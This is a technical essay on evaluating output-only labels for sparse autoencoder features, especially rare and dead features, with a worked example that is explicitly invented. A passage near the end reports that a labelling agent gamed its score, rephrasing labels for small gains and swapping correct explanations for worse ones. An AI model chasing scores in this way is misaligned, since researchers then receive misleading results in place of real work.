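Choosing between labels by their input scores can favour the wrong one. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked the labels generated by Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, for the first 50 features of a layer 20 SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They rejected 19. For 7 of these, the feature seemed mainly to predict the next token, but the label described only an input pattern.

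For one feature that mainly affects output, a human researcher wrote that it predicts a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Delphi's description of the input pattern scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could steer the model to find effects on output, but it rarely did so because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. The sample is small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne decided themselves which features were mainly about output. But their result agrees with the slight negative relation that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing scores and scores for describing an intervention.

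#### Steering with the selected features

A correct output label doesn't guarantee useful steering. Arad and colleagues selected features using an output score, which checks whether clamping a feature promotes its VocabProj tokens. This nearly doubled the average AxBench score in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues tried the same filter on 500 concept-feature pairs in layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B and found no such gain. They also had a language model select features by reading DAFI's descriptions and scores. Averaged over different numbers of retained features, this did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

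The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, so Liu and colleagues don't treat their result as a refutation. In the 2B model, features with high output scores less reliably produced fluent text that followed the instructions, and at higher strengths the model mostly repeated itself. Generating and reading some text at the intended strength is therefore worthwhile before relying on a feature for steering, even if its label accurately describes the tokens it promotes.

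## What has been shown for rare and dead features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared output-only and activation-based labels by averaging scores over randomly chosen features. They didn't split the results by firing rate, so the scores don't show whether VocabProj and TokenChange work as well for a feature that fires once in a million tokens as for one that fires once in a hundred. In a separate experiment, they used text built from output-only evidence to try to make dead features fire. Many did, but the experiment had no control group and tested the labels only indirectly.

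### The missing breakdown by firing rate

Dead features are probably absent from the main comparison altogether. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took their activation-based labels for SAE features from Neuronpedia, which can't provide one for a feature with no recorded activations. They don't explain how they handled such features, but their error margins give a clue. The usual 95% margin for a score $s$ measured on $n$ features is

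$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The researchers sampled 1,280 features from Llama's MLP SAEs, so a score of 56.4% should have a margin of error of 2.7 points, but the published margin is 2.9. Together, the margins for these SAEs imply a sample of about 1,130 features, 12% fewer than 1,280. For Gemma's residual stream, they imply about 2,000 features out of 2,080. For the Llama neurons, which activate on almost every token, the margins match the full sample of 2,560. The simplest explanation is that the researchers dropped features without an activation-based label, though other gaps in the data would have the same effect.

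The sample could still include rare features that fired at least once in Neuronpedia's scan. A first look at them would take little work, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues released their labels and Neuronpedia publishes firing rates, so someone could regroup the existing scores by firing rate. The rates shown on the website are too coarse for this. They are rounded to a thousandth of a percent, so 0.000% can mean anything up to 15 firings in the scan's 3.1 million tokens. The site's messages may not be reliable either, since one page shows a rate of 0.041%, or about 1,300 firings, next to the words "No Known Activations". This may only be a page-loading fault, but anyone sampling dead features should check the underlying data.

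No known later study reports the accuracy of output-only labels by firing rate. The closest is *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which sampled 50 features from each of three frequency bands. But it used a protein-structure model, and its test requires passages on which the feature fires. Other evaluations leave out the rarest features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, excludes features that fire on fewer than one token in a million. The verbalizer tests also leave out the rarest features, since Meng and colleagues tested only features with clear activating passages.

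### How the revival experiment worked

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, spread evenly over the layers and over residual-stream and MLP SAEs. For each one, they had Gemini write 150 sentences that ought to activate it according to its VocabProj and TokenChange labels. (Their appendix instead mentions VocabProj and activation-based labels, but a dead feature has no activation-based label, so this is presumably a slip.)

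They also built 1,450 prompts by drawing tokens at random from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. These included the tokens at the bottom of the lists, because a feature might fire on a concept that it suppresses. Each prompt consisted of the beginning-of-text marker and one or more of the listed tokens:

| Content of the prompt | Prompts per feature |
|---|---|
| A written sentence | 150 |
| 1 listed token | about 400 |
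| 2 listed tokens | 250 |
| 3 listed tokens | 250 |
| 5 listed tokens | 200 |
| 12 listed tokens | 200 |
| 25 listed tokens | 100 |
| 32 listed tokens | 50 |

The number of single-token prompts is inferred from the total, since the only detail given in the appendix is that there was one for each token. The explainer model's lists contain at most 140 different tokens, so the researchers must have used longer lists here.

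A feature counted as revived if it fired on any of the 1,600 prompts. The prompts revived 491 residual-stream features and 85 MLP features, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues report as 62% and 9.1%. Of the revived features, 70 (12%) fired on a written sentence and 423 (73%) fired on a single listed token after the marker.

The counts and percentages are inconsistent. If 491 is 62% of the residual-stream features, there were about 792 of them, and if 85 is 9.1% of the MLP features, there were about 934. That makes 1,726 instead of 1,850, and the two groups should have been equal in size. The 62% may come from dividing all 576 revived features by the 925 features in one group, in which case the correct figure for the residual stream is about 53%. Under either reading, about a third of all the features fired, and the success rate was far higher in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' abstract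 in the ACL conference proceedings repeats the claim about dead features without giving any counts.

### Why the experiment needs a control

With 1,600 attempts per feature, even a small chance of success on each prompt adds up. Suppose that any odd prompt, whatever its tokens, makes a given feature fire with probability 0.1%. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

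$$1 - 0.999^{1600} \approx 0.80$$

A 0.06% chance per prompt of reviving a given feature would be enough to revive 62% of features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report trying prompts made from unrelated tokens, so their result doesn't show how much the choice of tokens mattered.

Ordinary text would be the wrong control. The prompts for one feature contain roughly 12,000 tokens, assuming 20 per sentence. A feature that never fired in 3.1 million tokens of ordinary text probably has a rate below one in a million, so it would have only about a 1% chance of firing in another 12,000. Running a little more text therefore doesn't by itself explain the high revival rate. But a single word, or 32 unconnected words, is very unlike the text in the scan, and the model's activations on it may be unusual too.

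The scan contains very little text of this kind. It consists of 24,576 passages, so at most 24,576 of the about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary can have appeared at the very start of a passage. A feature that fires only when a particular token comes first would usually look dead, even though a single-token prompt would easily make it fire.

The promoted tokens can also be odd. Neuronpedia lists a dead feature in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B that promotes "UpInside", "ReusableCell" and "DrawerToggle", all fragments of names used in code for phone apps. The list is coherent, and a label about app development would be reasonable. Neuronpedia's list for a dead feature in layer 12 is much harder to label because it mixes the programming names "ChildScrollView" and "DockStyle" with Arabic, Russian and Turkish words and a run of closing brackets.

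Some strange tokens may appear in lists whatever the feature does. The tokens that the layer 12 feature suppresses most include "LabelTagHelper" and "tagHelperRunner". A similar token, "CreateTagHelper", is near the bottom of the list for an unrelated feature in layer 21, whose top tokens are mostly forms of "dead" and "beat". Three lists are far too few to establish a pattern, but projecting random directions through the unembedding matrix would show which tokens appear regularly.

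A good control would test each dead feature on the prompts that the researchers made for a different dead feature in the same layer. These prompts would be just as numerous and odd, but unrelated to the feature being tested. The token lists would account for most of the successes if features fired on 62% of their own sets and 10% of the borrowed ones, but for almost none if both figures were near 60%.

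Running the whole vocabulary through the model, one token at a time, would be even more informative. Liu and colleagues did this to describe features that were known to fire. For Gemma 2 2B, it takes about 512,000 tokens, including the markers, and one pass covers every feature. The results would show whether the tokens that trigger a dead feature appear in its output list more often than chance predicts.

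#### The difference between residual-stream and MLP features

Token embeddings may explain the gap between 62% and 9.1%. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and its features tend to have similar encoder and decoder directions. The embedding of a token at the top of a feature's VocabProj list therefore points partly along the feature's encoder direction. When that token is the whole prompt, its embedding makes up much of the residual stream in the early layers, which may be enough to make the feature fire. An MLP SAE's input is only what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so it doesn't include the embedding directly.

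If this explanation is right, the listed tokens do trigger the feature, and the label may well be right for a feature that responds to a single piece of code. But the method would also work less well in models with separate input and output matrices, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and most revivals should be in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only Gemma and don't report results by layer.

#### The features revived by sentences

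The 70 features that fired on a written sentence are fewer than 4% of the sample, but they are better evidence for the labels, because the sentences are closer to normal text and Gemini wrote them from the labels instead of copying a token list. At 20 tokens each, the 150 sentences contain 3,000 tokens. Even a feature that fires once in a million tokens would have only a 0.3% chance of firing in that much ordinary text, so about 5 of the 1,850 features would fire by chance. Firings tend to cluster, so the number expected by chance could be several times higher, but 70 still seems too many to be explained by chance.

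Gemini's style might explain some of the excess, since it differs from that of the Pile, the collection Neuronpedia scanned. A comparison with sentences written for other features' labels would control for this too.

### What a single firing shows

The criterion for revival was lenient, though tiny positive activations could not meet it, because the SAEs in this experiment set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Still, one success in 1,600 attempts is weak evidence of what the feature responds to in general. A prompt of 32 random tokens has many properties besides containing words from the list, and any of these could have made the feature fire.

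An example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, feature 64628 in layer 23, illustrates the problem. Clamping it made the model write about games. Its VocabProj label is "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", and the top tokens in its list all relate to games and players. The prompt that made it fire was a bold heading, "Player Agency", followed by "Choices and consequences, branching narratives."

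Although this example fits the label, the feature must respond to something much narrower than gaming in general. The Pile contains plenty of text about games, so a general gaming feature should have fired many times in 3.1 million tokens. Perhaps this one needs the vocabulary of game design, or this particular format, with a bold heading and a clipped list. Chatbots often write like that, but the Pile dates from 2020, before such text was widespread. Both explanations are guesses, and one activating prompt can't distinguish between them.

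The label describes the feature's effect much better than it describes when the feature fires, because it matches nearly all of the text generated with the feature clamped. "Promotes words about gaming" therefore seems right, but "fires on gaming" is almost certainly too broad.

A sentence's failure to activate a feature doesn't prove the label wrong either. Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write texts similar to the ones on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on those too. Many features with a clear, interpretable pattern often did not. So although most sentences in the revival experiment failed, some of the labels may be roughly correct but missing a condition.

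### Are the directions themselves meaningful?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that many dead features are real and that the scan lacked text that activates them. The decoder direction doesn't depend on the corpus scanned, so a lack of examples doesn't make an output-only label any worse. A feature's failure to fire on one collection is also weak evidence that it is useless, since Paulo and colleagues found that most of the features that never fired on one general-purpose collection did fire on another.

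Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that VocabProj and TokenChange often make the revived features easy to interpret, and that the resulting labels pass the output test, but they don't say how many passed. The judge chooses among three sets of text, so it would pick the right one for about 192 of the 576 revived features even if every label were useless. The output test doesn't need a feature to fire naturally, so running it on all 1,850 dead features would have tested output-only labels more directly than trying to revive the features.

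The opposing view is that a direction seldom used in training may be poorly fitted. The training objective includes the squared reconstruction error, and its gradient with respect to the decoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i}\lVert\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\rVert_2^2 = -2h_i(\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}})$$

The gradient is zero when the activation $h_i$ is zero, so the reconstruction error can't improve the decoder direction of a feature that never fires in training. Unless another part of training changes it, this direction stays close to where it began, and an output-only label would describe that starting point. A feature that fires a few hundred times gets some training, but its direction may still be rough. Neuronpedia's scan can't distinguish these two cases because it covers much less text than a typical SAE training run.

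A feature can end up unused for reasons other than representing a rare concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions a bad starting direction, a sparsity penalty that suppresses the feature too early, and competition from features that have already captured the common patterns.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that subtracting the average activation before training reduced the number of dead features. In a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 features trained this way captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary SAE with 8,192 features captured 73. The ordinary SAE had more than enough features to represent the missing concepts, so at least some of its dead features were probably training failures. Language models may differ, but the result makes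 it risky to assume that a dead feature stands for something the corpus lacks.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared normal SAEs with versions whose decoder directions could not move freely from their starting points during training. In a test of activation-based labels on 200 features, the restricted version scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90. A feature can therefore have a clear pattern in its activating text even if its decoder direction has learned little. An activation-based label could still be accurate for such a feature, but an output-only label might describe mostly noise.

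### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could study labels at low firing rates by making common features look rare. They would start with features that fire on about one token in 10,000, so a scan of 200 million tokens would provide around 20,000 firings of each. They would set aside half of the documents for scoring, then hide most of the activating documents in the other half from the explainer model.

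Hiding 999 of every 1,000 documents in which a feature fires would make a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens imitate one that fires once in 10 million. A scan as long as Neuronpedia's would then contain 0.31 firings on average instead of about 310. Hiding whole documents rather than individual examples preserves the natural clustering of firings.

The researchers would write a new activation-based label at each simulated rate. The VocabProj and TokenChange labels would stay the same because neither method uses activating text. Scoring all the labels on the held-out documents would show how few examples an activation-based label can have before an output-only label becomes better. Nobody knows whether this happens at ten examples or at one, and the number may differ between describing a feature's inputs and describing its effects.

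Simulated rarity can't show whether truly rare features have worse decoder directions, because the features it uses were common during training. Testing this would require features with a wide range of natural firing rates. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a model for reporting the results. It examines how well the overall content of a text predicts whether a feature is active, and it groups features into frequency bands that widen by a constant factor, because both chance accuracy and the number of positive examples depend on how often a feature fires.

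The input test has the same problem, since a useless label passes less often the more rarely the feature fires. Rare features could therefore score lower because of the test, even if their labels are no worse. Testing each feature with a label from another feature in the same band would measure the pass rate expected by chance. With about 400 features per band, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two bands.

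Input tests that use real activating text would require scanning about 20 billion tokens for features that fire once in a billion. The output test needs no scan, so it could cover every frequency band as well as the dead features. If output-only labels for features that fire once in a billion tokens scored as well on this test as output-only labels for common features, there would be much less reason to worry about poorly fitted directions. If scores fell towards one in three, the level of guessing, the labels would be uninformative for the features that have no other source of labels.

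A version that takes more compute would make a few known concepts rare during training. The researchers would remove most of the text about these concepts from the training data, train a new SAE, and look for features that match the original ones. Comparing the decoder directions and VocabProj labels of the matched features would show how much text about a concept the SAE must be trained on before the label becomes reliable. For some concepts, the new SAE might have no matching feature.

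## Checking a label when no activating text is known

A researcher can test an output-only label even when no scan has found text that activates the feature. This procedure uses sentences that a language model writes from the label, text that the model under study generates with the feature clamped, and a small amount of real text selected using the label. Most of these parts come from published work, but no known study has tried the whole procedure on rare features.

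The example below uses an invented feature and invented results. The feature belongs to an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and never fired in Neuronpedia's scan. Its VocabProj list starts with "hive", "bees", "honey", "colony" and "apiary", and the explainer model labelled it "beekeeping".

### Screening the token list

The step before testing the label is to check whether the token list has a theme, using Liu and Deng's screen. Projecting a hundred random vectors through the unembedding matrix and calculating the same measures for their token lists also helps, because it gives a baseline. If the feature's list is no more coherent than the best few random lists, any theme probably comes from the explainer model, and the procedure stops without a label. The beekeeping list passes this check easily.

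A feature can fail the screen without being noise, since it may steer attention or promote fragments of a long name. For a feature in the first half of the model, it is worth also screening the TokenChange list before giving up.

### Sentences from the label and from another label

A language model writes 20 sentences that should activate the feature according to its label. It then follows the same instructions to write 20 more from the label of a different rare feature in the same layer. The second set is the control that the revival experiment lacked. A sentence from either set counts as activating the original feature if that feature fires on any of its tokens. If the SAE allows tiny activations, the activation must exceed a threshold chosen in advance.

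If the label has nothing to do with the feature's trigger, a sentence that makes the feature fire is equally likely to come from either set. When the feature fires on $k$ sentences, the chance that all of them come from its own set is

$$\binom{20}{k}\Big/\binom{40}{k}$$

This is 24% for two sentences, 5.3% for four and 2.4% for five. If the feature also fires on borrowed sentences, it takes more to pass:

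| Borrowed sentences that fire | Own sentences needed | Chance of doing this well with an unrelated label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 3.2% |

The beekeeping feature fires on two of its own sentences and none of the borrowed ones, so it doesn't pass.

Anyone labelling many features can reuse the sentences written for other features as controls. Suppose a feature fires on two of the 20 sentences written for its own label and on none of the 400 written for 20 other labels. If the two firings are independent, this would happen by chance only 0.2% of the time. If the same odd word caused both, the chance that it appeared under the label being tested, rather than one of the other 20, is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

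A label can pass this comparison and still be much too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, tried to falsify labels with close negative sentences, which they selected by similarity. Liu and colleagues have a language model write such near misses. They calculate the share $C$ of fitting texts on which the feature fires and the share $R$ of near misses on which it stays silent, then combine them as

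$$S = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

A label with $C$ = 0.9 and $R$ = 0.4 scores 0.55, lower than the simple average of 0.65. A label passes only if both shares are at least 0.8.

Near misses can show that a label is too broad. Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Qwen3 4B was about English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the feature didn't fire on "won't" or "don't", and concluded that it detects "can't". A rare feature is especially likely to have a trigger this narrow, because a broad one would have appeared in the scan.

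### Repeating the output test

A useless label passes one trial of the output test a third of the time, so a single pass means little. In six independent trials, the chance of five or more passes is

$$6\left(\tfrac13\right)^5\tfrac23+\left(\tfrac13\right)^6=\tfrac{13}{729}\approx1.8\%$$

This rule also rejects many correct labels. If the judge picks the right text for a correct label 75% of the time, the label passes at least five of six trials only 53% of the time. Requiring at least eight passes in twelve trials raises that to 84%, while a useless label still has only a 1.9% chance of being accepted.

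These figures hold only if each trial uses newly generated text, two new decoy features and a random order of presentation. If the judge saw the same three sets twelve times, it would mostly repeat one decision.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues mixed text from positive and negative clamping, but here it's better to use only positive values. In a few extra trials, one decoy can be text generated with the same feature clamped to a negative value. If the label is backwards, the judge will tend to choose that text.

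In the example, the judge picks the right set in 10 of 12 trials. The feature therefore seems to promote beekeeping words, although it is still unclear from the sentences when it fires.

Even with a 1.9% error rate, testing many features can lead to many wrong labels being accepted. If 100 of 1,000 labels are correct, the twelve-trial rule would accept about 84 correct labels and 17 wrong ones, so about one accepted label in six would be wrong.

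Running more trials whenever a label narrowly fails makes false passes more common. Khera proposes a framework in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* that lets researchers stop at any sample size without making false passes more common. It also controls the share of false discoveries across a large dictionary. Khera's tests remove features from the model instead of clamping them, but the same kind of calculation suits the output test.

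The score starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by 2.25 after each pass and by 0.375 after each failure. These multipliers compare a 75% chance of passing with a useless label's one-third chance: 0.75 ÷ (1/3) and 0.25 ÷ (2/3). For a useless label, the expected multiplier is 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 50 is at most 2%, however many trials the tester runs. Testing can stop when the score reaches 50. Five passes in a row give 57.7, which is enough, but six passes and one failure give 48.7, so another trial is needed.

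### Retrieving real text with the label

Retrieval is useful for rare concepts but needs some text or a description to start from, and the label can now serve as the description. For a beekeeping label, an embedding model or a keyword search can find perhaps 2,000 passages on the subject, and only those need to go through the language model and the SAE. At 256 tokens each, they contain 512,000 tokens, about a ninth of the 4.72 million that Liu and colleagues report for Neuronpedia's scan.

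Suppose the feature fires once in 10 million tokens of general text but 1,000 times as often in text about beekeeping. The retrieved passages would contain about 51 firings on average, while random passages of the same length would contain 0.05. Embedding 10 billion tokens for retrieval with a 100-million-parameter model takes about as much compute as scanning 500 million tokens with Gemma 2 2B, but it only has to be done once for all features. A keyword index takes much less compute.

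*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the nearest published work, uses feature labels to find texts. Given a query about some property of a text, such as its tone, it selects features whose labels match and ranks texts by how strongly those features fire. This method matched or beat the alternatives, so the labels were accurate enough to find suitable texts. However, the labels were activation-based, so the result only indirectly supports retrieving text with an output-only label.

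Searching with an output-only label may also find the wrong texts, because a feature's trigger and its effect often involve different concepts. It is therefore worth retrieving passages on any subject that contain the promoted words and checking whether the feature fires just before them. For example, a feature that helps predict "apiary" might fire on "the bees returned to the".

In the example, the feature fires in 14 retrieved passages from 11 documents and in none of the 2,000 passages retrieved for another feature's label. The researcher sets aside five of the 11 documents for checking the new label, reads the hits from the other six, and finds that they are all about treating hives for varroa mites, a parasite of honeybees. The new label, "treating beehives for mites", also fits the hits in four of the five documents set aside.

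Testing the revised label then requires a new set of sentences. The feature fires on 12 of 20 sentences that fit the label, on none of 20 borrowed sentences, and on one of 20 near misses about routine hive inspections or mites on chickens. The label is clearly related to the trigger, but 60% is below the 80% that Liu and colleagues require, so the label probably still lacks a condition.

If the feature never fires on the retrieved passages, its firing rate on that kind of text is probably below about 1 in 170,000, assuming firings are independent. The label might still correctly describe the feature's effect on the output.

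#### Searching the vocabulary instead

Another way to look for a trigger is to run every vocabulary token through the model by itself. If that finds nothing, putting another word before each token may help. Liu and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B that didn't fire on any of 255,994 tokens when each followed only the beginning-of-text marker. When they put "Despite" before each token in a random sample of 50,000, four made the feature fire. A full scan with "Despite" found 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable".

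Each full scan takes about 770,000 tokens, so trying every possible opening word is impractical. The token list, or the sentences that came closest to activating the feature, may suggest a few to try. Closeness is the value of $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i + b_i$ before the SAE sets low values to zero, which one can calculate even for a feature that never fires.

### What to record

The two tests can disagree. When they do, the feature's database entry should show the disagreement, because a label with no qualification would suggest that the label had passed both tests.

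| Sentences | Output test | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | "Fires on X, promotes Y" |
| Fail | Pass | "Promotes Y, trigger unknown" |
| Pass | Fail | "Fires on X, effect unknown" |
| Fail | Fail | No label |

Before retrieval, the example belonged in the second row. Its final entry would be "fires on treating beehives for mites, promotes beekeeping words", along with the test results. The feature fired on 12 of 20 own sentences, none of 20 borrowed ones and one of 20 near misses, and the label passed 10 of 12 output trials. The next person could tell from the low share of own sentences that activated the feature that the description of the trigger needs more work.

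The entry should also include the clamping strengths, the text collections searched and the number of tokens searched. If the feature has no label, it should also keep the token lists and the failed candidates. Someone with a more suitable corpus can then continue the work, and readers are less likely to mistake the missing label for evidence that the feature is meaningless.

### Common errors and their signs

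#### Labels that fit many features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, knowing a label left as much uncertainty about which feature it described as a choice between about seven equally likely features.

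The collection probably overstates the problem, because its most common labels are nearly all about grammar. More than half of the repeated labels also appear in several layers, and a model may well represent the same concept in more than one layer. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat even more often but didn't measure this.

Detection can't reveal a collision because it compares the label with only one feature's texts. McCann proposes a test in which a judge uses the label to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 50%.

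This test needs activating text, but the output test can be adapted to do something similar by replacing the random decoys with the two features whose decoder directions are most similar to the target's. If a label passes with random decoys but its accuracy drops to about a third with these, which is chance, it describes the group rather than the feature. "Insects" would probably do this in the example. Searching the dictionary's existing labels for the same wording takes almost no effort and catches the most obvious cases.

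#### Themes invented from noise

The explainer model may have invented a theme if its label changes completely when it receives a different half of the token list, or if few of the tokens fit the label. To check the fit, a judge can count how many of the top 50 tokens match the label and how many tokens in another feature's list do. The explainer model should also be allowed to answer that there is no theme.

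A high score is weak evidence, since partly untrained SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Running a few random directions through the whole procedure, including labelling, shows how often it accepts a direction that the SAE never learned.

A related error is to label a feature with a concept when it responds only to words that often accompany that concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, suspect that features said to represent reasoning are often mislabelled in this way. They test such features by inserting tokens into text and having a language model look for counterexamples. In the beekeeping case, one could insert "varroa" into a recipe. If the feature fires just as strongly there, the label should describe the word.

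#### Promotion and suppression confused

A label is probably backwards if its words match the bottom of the VocabProj list or the tokens that become less likely under positive clamping. With a backwards label, the judge will also tend to choose the negatively clamped text in the additional output trials. The simplest precaution is to write the output label from the promoted tokens alone and store the suppressed ones separately.

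### Agents that test and revise labels

Several research groups have built agents that propose a label, test it and revise it. Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, uses GPT-5 in four roles. It starts with the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes four candidate labels. For each candidate, it writes a test text, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries a different text. Because it can accept more than one candidate, it can describe a feature with several unrelated triggers.

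Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia labels, which GPT-5 also wrote. Generative accuracy is the same kind of measure as SAEExplainer's generation score, and predictive accuracy is a version of simulation scoring. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | Generative: Neuronpedia | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: Neuronpedia | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
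| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Each row covers only ten features. The larger gains are in generative accuracy, which is very close to what SAGE checks while revising its labels. SAGE doesn't use token lists or clamping, and it can't start on a silent feature because it needs activating passages and none are known. Candidate labels from VocabProj, TokenChange and a verbalizer could serve as the starting point instead, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

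The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built can look up the tokens a feature promotes and clamp the feature. It can also write texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, matched pairs that differ in one element, and texts meant to disprove its current hypothesis. On 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, its labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and an embedding-based score. Labels from Delphi, which writes each one in a single pass, averaged 83.8%, and labels by human interpretability researchers averaged 67.6%.

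Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this weak evidence that the features limit the scores. But the scores also seem to penalise careful labels. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

The agent often tried to raise its score instead of explaining the feature. In one run, it rephrased a label 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. In others, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. Running the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature and relied on activations from 30 million tokens of text. Detection and fuzzing don't work for a silent feature, so an agent for rare features would need a reward based on the output test. That reward might also encourage the agent to use clamping.

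DAFI, an agent built by Liu and colleagues, comes closest to the procedure in this section. It chooses each repair according to which test failed. If the feature doesn't fire on fitting texts, DAFI narrows the label to the tokens that worked. If the feature fires on near misses, DAFI adds exclusions. If the output score is low, DAFI examines more tokens or clamps the feature in different contexts. DAFI describes the input, the output and the connection between them, and all three descriptions passed for 8% of 250 features at first and for 80% after revision.

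DAFI also stores repairs that worked and reuses them. On 50 held-out features, the pass rate rose from 58% to 92% as DAFI processed 120 others. Liu and colleagues don't report results by firing rate, so it's unclear whether repairs learned from common features help with rare ones.

Repeated revision also raises the chance that a useless label passes by luck. If a useless label has a 5% chance of passing each round, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance that at least one passes. Even at 1.8% per round, the chance is 17%. After an agent has settled on a label, the label should go through one more test, with new sentences and decoys that were not used in the revisions.
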